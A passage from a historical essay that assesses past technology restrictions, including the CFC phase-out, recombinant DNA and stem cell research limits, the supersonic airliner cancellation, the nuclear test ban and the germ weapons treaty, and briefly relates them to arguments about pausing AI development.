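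His measure also depends on sellers charging what the market will bear. Smith reports that DuPont held its prices down after the treaty to keep customers for its substitutes. If so, prices in those years understated the marginal cost, which would make the early overestimates smaller than they look and the later underestimates larger.

Other figures are more favourable to the phase-out. According to The American Prospect, the EPA's figure for the cost per kilogram fell from $3.55 in 1988 to $2.45 in 1993, although the target had become much stricter. The magazine also reports that CFC-free air conditioning was forecast to cost $650 to $1,200 per car and eventually cost $40 to $400. These numbers need not contradict Hammitt's, because the average cost can fall even if the last few kilograms turn out to be expensive.

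### The costs that did arise

Owners of old equipment had to refit it, replace it or pay more for a shrinking supply of CFCs. Lieberman complained that manufacturers were rushing untried systems into use at consumers' expense, and expected more breakdowns. The government evidently saw some risk in moving too fast, since it asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for sale in 1995. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a later paper by Lieberman, still called the treaty's costs substantial. Small producers, especially in developing countries, also lost business because they could not compete in the market for the more complex substitutes.

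The phase-out also led to smuggling. Developing countries had later deadlines, so traders could buy CFCs there legally and sell them illegally in countries where production had ended, often for use in old car air conditioners.

The HFCs that replaced CFCs warm the climate, a harm the EPA had foreseen only in general terms when it listed "unknown environmental hazards" among the items it could not price. Kilogram for kilogram, HFC-134a warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so the switch did not create the problem, but it left governments with a second group of chemicals to phase down. An EPA working paper, *The Social Costs of Hydrofluorocarbons and the Large Climate Benefits*, is about the case for phasing down HFCs faster.

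The best verdict on DuPont's 1975 warning is that restriction had a real cost but did not bring ruin. The restrictions went well beyond anything proposed in 1975, and companies kept making refrigerators, foam and electronics.

### Losing business to countries outside the treaty

American producers had reason to fear acting alone. In the 1970s, European governments refused to follow the American ban on CFCs in aerosols, and European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban.

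That figure probably overstates how much business went to foreign rivals, because much of the loss came from a shrinking home market. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them close to their customers. If American firms supplied half the world's CFCs and their output halved while foreign output stayed level, their share would fall from a half to a third even if no customer changed supplier.

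The Montreal Protocol had two provisions that addressed the fear that producers in countries without restrictions would gain an advantage. It could not take effect until at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It also required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of its start, and provided for later bans on products containing them. A company that moved production to a country outside the treaty would therefore have lost access to most of its customers, and a government that stayed out would have cut its own producers off from those customers. DuPont's support had depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

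Trade bans alone might not have persuaded developing countries to join, since their consumption was low but growing fast. They objected that rich countries had caused the problem, and more of them joined after the London meeting promised them money and easier access to technology. Nearly every producing country eventually joined, which left few countries for the bans to affect and makes their effect hard to separate from the fund's.

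The EPA's 1988 analysis gives another reason for joint action. The agency estimated that the restrictions would cost Americans about $21 billion whether or not other countries took part, but would bring them $3.6 trillion in benefits with the treaty and $1.4 trillion without it.

### Was this an unusually easy case?

A sceptic could object that CFCs prove little because few companies made them and close substitutes were available. This is largely right about the producers. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the industry, and DuPont alone held 27 per cent of the world market in 1985. DuPont led the opposition to restriction but could therefore also gain the most from it, which is rare.

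The claim about substitutes is weaker. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, reports that recycling, lower emissions and "not-in-kind" substitutes, such as water in place of a solvent, replaced up to 85 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Similar chemicals therefore replaced a much smaller share than the objection implies. The chemicals also had many users. The EPA calculated that if five groups of users, including hospitals and firms that serviced car air conditioners, adapted quickly, the cost up to 2000 would fall from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion, even if everyone else was slow.

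The phase-out was easier because its costs were spread thinly over many products, while a few powerful companies expected to profit from it. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted in 1997 that restrictions on greenhouse gases would have the same advantage, because the costs would fall heavily on particular industries.

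## Pauses on research: recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cells

Limits on car exhaust and CFCs applied to products that companies already sold. A limit on research takes effect earlier, when nobody knows what the work will produce, so much of the harm it does is likely to be the loss of benefits the research would have brought. In the 1970s American biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms, and a city council then stopped some of the work again. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which disappointed many scientists.

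In both cases, scientists mostly predicted slower discoveries, later cures and the loss of America's lead in a new field, and few of the warnings were forecasts of ruin. The milder predictions are more believable than forecasts of economic collapse, but harder to check.

### The pause that biologists chose

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) describes how a colleague telephoned to object that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg gave up the experiment. By 1974 other scientists were planning similar ones, and a committee Berg led asked researchers to hold off on two kinds of work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one involved animal tumour viruses, and the other would have made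 bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant work could continue.

The committee published its request in July 1974, and the pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

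The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. They banned the most dangerous experiments and set four levels of containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory precautions (P-1) to sealed rooms with airlocks (P-4). They also required some of the riskier experiments to use weakened microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. The riskiest permitted work could not begin until suitable laboratories were ready. In the spring of 1977 two new P-4 laboratories were still "almost ready", Time reported, and experiments with animal tumour viruses were due to begin in one of them that summer, so the pause on those experiments lasted about three years.

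Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978. By then experts had largely stopped worrying about the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. Experts at a 1977 conference in Falmouth concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn it into a dangerous germ by accident. In 1974 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum calling for even tighter limits, but by April 1977 he was asking the NIH to loosen them.

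### What scientists predicted if Congress acted

Scientists had accepted limits they wrote themselves, but many of them fought a bill that Senator Edward Kennedy promoted in 1977. It would have created an 11-member national commission, with six members from outside biology, to set safety standards and license laboratories. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist who spoke for a group of scientific societies, said the bill would create an expensive and unneeded bureaucracy and give lay people too much authority, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

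Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, told senators that attempts by church or state to control intellectual work had produced "some of the sorriest chapters in human history". Lederberg (1977) wrote to two senators about the danger to scientific freedom. That October, one of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause argued that a House bill would hold back basic research and delay its benefits to the public. Other critics compared the bill to Lysenkoism, the Soviet state's enforcement of a false theory of heredity. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, called that comparison questionable because the bill was meant to decide what was safe, not what was true.

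Most of these scientists did not oppose federal rules in themselves, and many had urged Congress earlier that year to set uniform national standards because towns were beginning to write their own. Singer (1977), one of the organisers of Asilomar, warned in a letter that complications would follow if each locality regulated the work separately. She wanted the NIH guidelines to cover everyone, including private companies. Drug companies seem to have been calmer than the universities. According to a trade report filed with a letter from Fornell (1977), a patent administrator, they thought they could meet federal rules better than other laboratories, and those the reporters contacted said they were already following the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

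The forecast about federal legislation was *not tested*, because Congress considered more than a dozen bills over several years and passed none. Scientists' opposition was one reason, and fading fear of an accident was probably another. Politicians had also come to see biotechnology as an industry that Japan might take over if the United States faltered, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

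In 1977 scientists who opposed legislation pointed to the field's rapid progress, including the recent isolation of the gene for insulin. That progress came under the NIH guidelines, which were then at their strictest, so rules of that kind clearly did not stifle the field. This is indirect evidence that the Kennedy bill would have been harmless, but it isn't proof, because a licensing commission run mainly by non-biologists might have been slower and less willing to change its mind.

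### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Local restrictions took effect in Cambridge, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something might crawl out of it, "such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Harvard and MIT agreed to stop P-3 work, which required airlocks and restricted access, while a board of eight citizens studied the risks.

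The moratorium ran for another three months while the board worked. It heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council passed an ordinance in February, with a vote in favor from Vellucci, who had wanted a ban.

P-3 work at the two universities had therefore stopped for about seven months. The best-documented loss was that of Tom Maniatis, then a young assistant professor at Harvard, who moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy. He went on to develop important techniques for isolating genes, Gizmodo reports. Harvard lost him, at least for a time, but he could continue his research elsewhere because the moratorium covered only one city. Under a nationwide ban, he would have had to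 leave the country to do so.

Companies came to Cambridge anyway. In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based firm, announced plans to research and make recombinant DNA products in the east of the city. McKibben (1980) reported that the council responded by reviving the review board to consider manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that the council later extended its rules and made companies share the cost of enforcement, and that only Vellucci voted against this. Over the following decades the Boston area became the world's leading centre of biotechnology.

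Some accounts credit the rules with much of Cambridge's growth. According to WGBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), scientists think Cambridge became a global centre because of the 1976 hearing. Cambridge Day gives a similar account. These are anniversary pieces, and growth alone is weak evidence that the rules helped.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, offers a more specific explanation, which MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) summarises. Venture capitalists would pay for exciting ideas, but young companies also needed loans for laboratories and factories. A bank making a construction loan wanted to know whether the building would still have its permits in ten years. Banks could judge this from the city's rules because those rules, unlike the NIH's, covered private companies and their products as well as federally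 funded research.

The companies' behaviour supports this. When the city accidentally left the ordinance out of its published bylaws in the late 1970s, Biogen reminded officials to put it back. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council and property developers later asked other towns for similar rules. Businesses seldom request rules they expect to hurt them, though a company that already complies may also like a rule that hinders newcomers.

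Cambridge's universities probably contributed more to the boom than its ordinance did. They supplied trained staff, and their professors helped to found several of the companies. California is only a rough comparison, but the industry grew there too, and some of its firms at first looked for places with weaker rules. Clear rules were therefore not essential to a biotechnology boom, although they may have made it easier to build in a crowded city. Any benefit came from the ordinance, not from the seven-month moratorium before it. The verdict for Cambridge is *little cost came*.

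### The limits on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so doctors hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) explain in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* that the usual method of isolating them destroys an embryo two to four days old. Congress had already barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from the company Geron.

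In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH announced that it would fund research on existing cell lines. A cell line is a stock of cells that researchers keep alive and dividing in the laboratory. The Bush administration froze the funding applications, and in August 2001 it announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on lines that existed at that date but not on new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund research on any line.

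Whether the Bush policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. It led to the first federal funding the field had received, but it was tighter than scientists had come to expect. Many of the approved cell lines were also of little use for treating patients, because researchers had grown most of them on mouse cells, which contaminated them.

Scientists and journalists warned that the United States would fall behind other countries, and supporters of the research said the limits would delay new treatments. Some scientists cut back. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said "I'm limiting my effort in this field", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. To work on new lines, a researcher had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

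### How far American research fell behind

The forecast that America would fall behind was specific enough to test. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the papers that cited them each year up to 2007. It treated each citation as a sign that someone was building on the original work, and sorted the citing papers by whether the main contact author was in the United States.

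Other countries were catching up in many sciences, so the researchers compared stem cells with RNA interference, a method of switching off individual genes. American scientists had also pioneered it in 1998, it was just as fashionable, and the Bush policy did not affect it. Few laboratories worked on both, so scientists were unlikely to have switched from one to the other.

The calculation is a ratio version of the difference-in-differences method. In an example with invented numbers, American and foreign scientists published equal numbers of papers in each field before 2001. Afterwards, Americans published 50 papers for every 100 foreign ones on stem cells, and 85 for every 100 on RNA interference.

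relative American output = 0.50 ÷ 0.85 = 0.59

American stem cell research would then be 41 per cent below the level that the other field leads one to expect.

The real estimates also allow for the age of each paper and the year of each citation. They put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent, but it changed a great deal over time:

| Period | American output below the expected level |
|---|---|
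| 2001 | 51 per cent |
| 2002–03 | 59 per cent |
| 2004–07 | 29 per cent |

The low point came in 2003. By 2007, American output was no longer statistically distinguishable from the expected level. This does not show that output had fully recovered, because estimates from 16 original papers are imprecise.

The timing makes it harder to blame the policy alone. Output was already down by half in 2001, but Bush did not announce his decision until August of that year, and the researchers estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists. That may be right, but it left little time to affect output in 2001, because nobody knew who had won until December.

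The other difficulty is that when Furman and colleagues compare research on human embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall is clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily move between the two fields. But if Americans had moved from human embryonic cells to the others, the gap should have looked larger. American work on other stem cells seems to have slipped as well, either because the policy discouraged the whole field or for some unrelated reason.

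### Private money, foreign partners and a substitute

The recovery was uneven. The average shortfall was about 33 per cent at the 25 leading American research universities, where output recovered almost completely after 2003, and 46 per cent elsewhere, where it recovered only partially. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006, which few universities could have matched. Foreign collaboration also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not significantly after that.

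State governments contributed less to the recovery than one might expect. Several approved money for the research, but none paid any out until New Jersey did in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* nevertheless argues that the Bush policy increased total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists into paying. That is plausible, but it is less convincing that the policy increased research, since some of the money went on duplicate laboratories and published output fell.

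In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into induced stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones. Researchers did the same with human cells the following year. Making these cells did not require destroying embryos, so the federal limits did not apply. Induced cells came too late to explain the recovery that began in 2004, but they gave later researchers a substitute for many purposes. Yamanaka's team had used knowledge of embryonic cells to choose which genes to try, so induced cells did not make the embryonic work redundant. President Obama lifted the limit on new lines in March 2009.

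The United States fell behind for several years, as predicted, which was *a real loss, though not ruin*. The prediction that patients would go without cures was *not tested*, because nobody can trace the missing papers to particular treatments.

### Why the damage was limited

| Restriction | Who imposed it | What it stopped | Length | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 pause | Scientists | Two kinds of recombinant experiment | About 7 months | Other recombinant work |
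| Cambridge moratorium | City council | P-3 work in one city | About 7 months | Moving elsewhere |
| Stem cell limits | President | Federal funding for work on new cell lines | About 7½ years | Private or state money, foreign partners |

The 1974 pause had the widest geographic reach of these, since its organizers asked biologists everywhere to stop. It was also short, and the organizers could end it once they agreed on safeguards. Stem cell researchers could not lift the limits on their funding themselves and had to wait for a new president, but they could keep working if they found other money. Neither episode is much of a guide to the harm that a long, worldwide ban on a whole field would do if researchers had no other funding and nowhere to move.

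### Discoveries that nobody can count

Critics of such limits can fairly point to forgone benefits. Furman and colleagues counted papers that built on known breakthroughs, but they acknowledge that their method cannot detect entirely new lines of research. Catching up on the number of papers by 2007 would not make up for a discovery that someone would have made in 2003 and that nobody has made since.

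Even a short delay could cause many deaths. If a future drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a seven-month pause makes it arrive seven months late, about 5,800 people die whom the drug would have saved. This estimate assumes that the paused experiments determined when the drug arrived. If clinical trials or manufacturing took longer than expected for other reasons, some or all of the lost time might have made no difference.

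The benefits of caution are uncertain too. Fredrickson noted that none of the feared hazards had appeared in the 15 years or so after Asilomar, while the techniques had produced an enormous amount of useful knowledge. A critic could conclude that the pause delayed valuable work and prevented nothing. Fredrickson thought the conference should not be judged by either fact, because the scientists there could not have known them.

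## Stopping while a rival continues: supersonic airliners, nuclear tests and biological weapons

American scientists lost part of their lead over foreign colleagues for several years because of the limits on stem cell funding. In trade and defence, people have forecast something more serious, that a country that holds back will lose to a rival that does not. Between 1963 and 1971 the United States gave up nuclear tests in the open air, renounced biological weapons and stopped paying for a supersonic airliner. Each time, opponents warned that a foreign competitor would gain.

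### The forecasts about the supersonic airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France announced Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), warned President Kennedy that month that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would have to "relinquish world civil transport leadership" and would lose more than 50,000 jobs. He said the country might even come to depend on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) traces how officials used this threat over the next nine years.

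Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport (SST) on 5 June 1963, a day after Pan American, the leading American overseas airline, ordered six Concordes. The prospect of that order had alarmed Vice-President Johnson and hastened Kennedy's decision. But Pan American's president, Juan Trippe, wanted a larger and faster American plane, and he later called the Concorde orders "a sort of an insurance program".

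The commercial case was weak from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program", according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the dispute. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews. A panel of officials found that the foreign threat was not materialising, and a group of outside experts recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the country "to continue to lead the world in air transport".

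The forecasts became more drastic as Congress turned against the project. In February 1971 William Magruder, who directed it for the government, warned in a speech that without the SST the country's aerospace industry might not survive "in its present form". Magruder (1971), *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by William M. Magruder*, contains both that speech and his testimony to a House subcommittee six days later. He told the subcommittee that the country would lose $10.1 billion in foreign sales and spend $7.0 billion on imported Concordes, worsening its trade balance by $17.1 billion between 1978 and 1990. He could raise the figure above $50 billion by including inflation and spare parts and using less favourable assumptions. He conceded that such projections showed only "possibilities of what could happen".

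Magruder also said 150,000 jobs were at risk. He counted 50,000 people who would build the plane, then tripled the number to include the work they would create for others. In a February 1971 pamphlet, the Aerospace Industries Association warned that the country would be "exporting 150,000 jobs to other nations". Few of these jobs existed yet. About 17,000 people were working on the two prototypes.

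The Senate voted 52 to 41 in December 1970 against funding the supersonic airliner, and both houses ended the programme the following March. This was a mild restriction, since Boeing could still build the plane with private money, though it didn't.

### The slump in Seattle

Seattle, Boeing's home city, was in deep trouble by then. A billboard asked the last person leaving the city to turn out the lights. Boeing cut 60,000 jobs and came close to bankruptcy, and unemployment in Seattle reached 16 per cent in 1971, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). KUOW's *What can Seattle's Boeing Bust teach us about tech layoffs* gives a peak of almost 14 per cent.

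Banel (2017) attributes the slump mostly to the cancellation of the SST, which would make Magruder's forecast look fairly good. The dates do not fit. The University of Washington's *Boeing Statistics* gives the company's workforce on 1 January of each year:

| Year | Boeing employees |
|---|---|
| 1968 | 148,672 |
| 1969 | 134,322 |
| 1970 | 107,962 |
| 1971 | 62,400 |
| 1972 | 64,020 |
| 1979 | 102,042 |

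Boeing had lost 86,000 employees before Congress ended the programme, and its workforce grew slightly over the year of the cancellation. The Daily Herald's *Layoffs often loom over Boeing work force* reports that the company's workforce in the Seattle region had also fallen, from 101,000 in 1968 to 42,000 by March 1971, the month of the final votes. Magruder himself said in his February speech that one Seattle worker in five was said to be looking for a job.

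The SST was supporting employment at Boeing while the rest of the company shrank. Magruder testified that the number of engineers on the project had peaked only in the autumn of 1970, and that factory work was due to peak in 1971. This is evidence against the idea that Boeing was laying people off because it expected to lose the SST.

Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, gives a better explanation. Military procurement fell as the Vietnam War wound down, employment on NASA's programmes dropped from 394,000 to 144,000 in five years, and orders for airliners collapsed in a recession. Boeing went 17 months without selling a plane to a major American airline, just after spending heavily on its new 747. National aerospace employment fell from over 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 in mid-1971. Even if all 17,000 people working on the SST had lost their jobs, they would have made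 up about 3 per cent of that decline.

The cancellation still harmed employment, though not to the point of ruin. It led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington state, and those workers had to look for jobs in one of the worst local markets in the country.

### What Concorde and the Tupolev achieved

Magruder's trade figures assumed that airlines would buy 380 Concordes if there were no American SST. Only 14 entered service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, which flew them until 2003. American airlines bought none, so the $7.0 billion of imports never happened. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, which Magruder expected to enter airline service as early as 1972, carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978.

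The lost exports look just as doubtful. Magruder's $10.1 billion depended on foreign airlines buying about 270 American SSTs. Laurence Moss, an engineer who campaigned against the project, told Congress that the plane would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. It would have gone on sale after the oil shock of 1973, to airlines that had just turned down Concorde. The government also banned commercial flights from making sonic booms over the United States, which closed inland routes to all supersonic airliners, including foreign ones.

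Magruder had predicted these losses only "if there is a viable Concorde", so on a strict reading his forecast was *not tested*. But he also told Congress that Concorde would probably be profitable and was a distinct threat. Because he presented the condition as likely and it was not met, his forecast failed in the way that mattered to the people who had to vote.

Better estimates of Concorde's prospects were available at the time. In 1965 the director of the CIA advised a cabinet-level committee to take British and French forecasts "with a grain of salt... quite a large one", and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed. Those who were optimistic about Concorde were mostly at the FAA, which ran the American supersonic transport (SST) project and needed a reason to speed it up. Horwitch writes that SST supporters praised Concorde's prospects while insisting that American technology was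 superior, so that Europe would be a serious competitor only if the United States failed to act.

The fear had some basis, though. The president of TWA told the committee that Concorde had "lousy seat-mile economics" and that he would love to skip it, but that he would have to buy it if the American plane fell further behind. An airline might buy a bad aircraft because its competitors had one. The United States could have come under the same pressure if enough airlines had been willing to lose money on Concorde, but too few were.

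One of Magruder's warnings proved more accurate. He feared that foreign airlines would turn to a European "family" of aircraft, including a planned 250-seat plane called the A300. The A300 became the first product of Airbus, which overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003. American makers, who had built about 84 per cent of the West's jet airliners in 1971, eventually lost their dominance. But Airbus won its customers with subsonic planes that were cheap to run, and it's hard to see how an expensive supersonic plane would have stopped it. Boeing remained one of the world's two leading makers of airliners, and the predicted collapse of the industry did not happen.

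### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August 1963, after years of trying to agree on a ban on all tests (National Security Archive, 2003). Underground tests remained legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

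Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate that "the signing was a mistake" and that ratification would be "an enormously greater mistake", Time reported. He worried mainly about missile defence. The Soviet Union had carried out many atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, and Teller thought it was ahead in developing weapons that could shoot down missiles. According to Past Daily, a sound archive, he made the same case on television on 1 September, although he considered a missile defence system unreliable at best.

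The military chiefs were less opposed. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force saw "net disadvantages" for the armed forces and worried about the Soviet lead in very large bombs. He said he would probably have recommended against the treaty when it was a proposal, but supported ratification now that the government had signed it. The other three chiefs said they would probably have backed it even as a proposal, according to a newspaper report, *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*.

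The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and better means of detecting violations. These demands were reasonable, since the Soviet Union had abruptly ended an informal pause in testing in 1961. Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

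A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, lists John Foster, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Admiral Lewis Strauss among the main opposing witnesses. In a speech reproduced in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one senator therefore overstated the agreement by claiming that every witness except Teller thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks.

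Weapons development hardly slowed, and much of the work that Teller thought the treaty would obstruct continued underground. The United States conducted several hundred underground tests before it stopped in 1992, more than it had conducted in the atmosphere. It used them to design warheads compact enough for one missile to carry several, each aimed at a different target. It never built a bomb as large as the Soviet ones that worried LeMay, and relied on more accurate missiles instead. In 1971 it even tested a warhead of nearly five megatons under an Alaskan island, for an interceptor missile called Spartan.

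Underground tests cannot show how a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would affect radar, which anyone planning a missile defence needs to know. Nobody can say how much this gap in knowledge would have mattered in a nuclear war, because there hasn't been one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences severely, and the United States closed its only site four years later.

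For weapons development, the verdict is *little cost came*. The claim that missile defence would fail in wartime for lack of atmospheric tests was *not tested*. Teller was objecting to the treaty that actually took effect, so a change in terms cannot explain his error, but he greatly overestimated how much the treaty would restrain American weapons work. Both superpowers continued developing weapons, so supporters of restraint cannot cite the treaty as proof that a country can safely stop.

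China refused to join and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France also kept testing in the atmosphere. Neither came close to overtaking the United States, which had an enormous head start.

### Germ weapons and Soviet cheating

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The Pentagon insisted that it had to develop chemical and biological weapons to match Soviet capabilities. Nixon rejected that argument in November 1969, as Time's *Defense* reported. He renounced germ warfare, even in retaliation, and ordered the military to destroy its biological weapons. He kept lethal chemical weapons, but only to respond to a similar attack.

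A few months later he gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to Matthew Meselson, a biologist who advised the government. At this stage the restraint was unilateral. In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which committed its members not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

Sceptics warned that the Soviet Union could cheat without anyone knowing. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors, and a laboratory that makes germ weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines from the outside.

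They were right. The Soviet Union joined the convention and was even one of its three official custodians, but its leaders secretly expanded their research and went on cheating for about two decades. *Dead Hand* (vipulmb, 2012), a blog post, excerpts the journalist David Hoffman's book about this. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation that Meselson at first found plausible. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson then led the team that traced the deaths to the military site.

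The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its biological weapons programme. It never used the weapons in a war against the United States, and there is no sign that they won it concessions. Its leaders kept much of the programme secret, which limited its value as a threat. Using the weapons would have risked nuclear retaliation.

### Why cheating and defeat need separate verdicts

Sceptics warned that the Soviet Union would continue its germ weapons work in secret and that the United States would be dangerously weaker as a result. People who remember the Soviet cheating tend to think the sceptics were right, while those who remember how the Cold War ended may think they were alarmists. Both groups judge the whole warning by only one of its two claims.

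Some invented numbers show how far apart the claims can be. Suppose that a rival is 90 per cent likely to break a treaty, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of the violation leading to defeat. Then:

chance of defeat through cheating = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

A forecaster could be almost certain that a rival will cheat and still have reason to put the risk of defeat at only 4.5 per cent, though many governments would find even that risk unacceptable.

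The Soviet Union cheated, as forecast, but the forecast defeat did not follow. There was no major war, so nobody saw how the Soviet weapons would have performed. Negotiators who judge the warning as a whole might call it wrong and trust the next unverified treaty too much, or call it right and reject any treaty that a rival could break, even when breaking it would gain the rival little. The secret programme also killed people in Sverdlovsk without giving the Soviet Union any strategic advantage.

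### Why restraint did not lead to defeat

Mutual restraint helped in only one of these cases. The test ban bound both superpowers, and each could detect the other's atmospheric explosions. The biological weapons convention also formally bound both, but neither could check whether the other was complying. Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner without a matching commitment from rival countries.

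A joint slowdown had been possible in aviation. In January 1966 Stephen Enke, an economist who worked for McNamara, went to Paris and London to discuss slowing both supersonic programmes in proportion. He found the British fatalistic about their losses and thought it was a good time for a slowdown. The British press got hold of his views, the FAA answered with a favourable report on Concorde, and nothing came of the idea. The French, meanwhile, wanted to start production quickly because they feared the American plane. Each side was using the other's project as a reason to hurry its own, although officials on both sides expected to lose money.

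The United States gave up supersonic airliners and germ weapons while rivals continued, and it avoided defeat, probably because the rivals' projects were worth little. Almost nobody wanted to buy Concorde, and germ weapons are slow and unpredictable in battle. The United States also had alternatives. Boeing had the 747, and the nuclear arsenal could deter a germ attack.

These cases offer little reassurance, because governments tend to give up weapons and projects they think they can do without. When American leaders believed a rival's weapon might be decisive, they seldom held back. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his government's main panel of nuclear scientists, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955. If Truman had refused, the forecast of defeat would have faced a much harder test than it did over Concorde.

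### Technologies that speed up their own progress

A more serious limitation of these cases is that none of these technologies does much to speed up its own development. Owning Concordes does not help an airline design a better aircraft, and a stock of anthrax does not help anyone invent the next weapon. A country that fell behind could usually catch up later by spending more, or decide that it had no need to. People who argue that slowing AI would hand the lead to China often think of AI as a technology in which each advance makes the next one quicker.

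A pause can leave a rival much further behind if the technology's progress is accelerating. If two rivals start out equal and the technology's power doubles every 12 months, one that pauses for a year will then stay at half the other's power. But if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3, the leader has eight times its starting power after 21 months. The rival that paused is only nine months into its first doubling, so the leader is more than four times as powerful and its lead is still growing. In a contest like that, two decades of undetected cheating could be decisive.

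The example assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's work and that nothing else, such as a shortage of equipment or money, slows the leader down. If either assumption is wrong, the gap will be narrower. Forecasters have also predicted compounding advantages that did not appear. Magruder argued that a technological lead would protect sales of the whole American range of aircraft, whereas falling behind in one generation would help foreigners win the next. The theory was reasonable, but the countries that built supersonic airliners gained almost no sales by doing so.

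## Bans on farm chemicals: DDT in 1972 and Sri Lanka in 2021

In 1971, Norman Borlaug warned the United Nations that people would starve if farmers lost their chemicals. He was a plant breeder whose high-yielding wheat had won him the Nobel Peace Prize the year before. Unlike the carmakers, the plastics industry and the managers of the supersonic airliner, he had no product of his own to defend.

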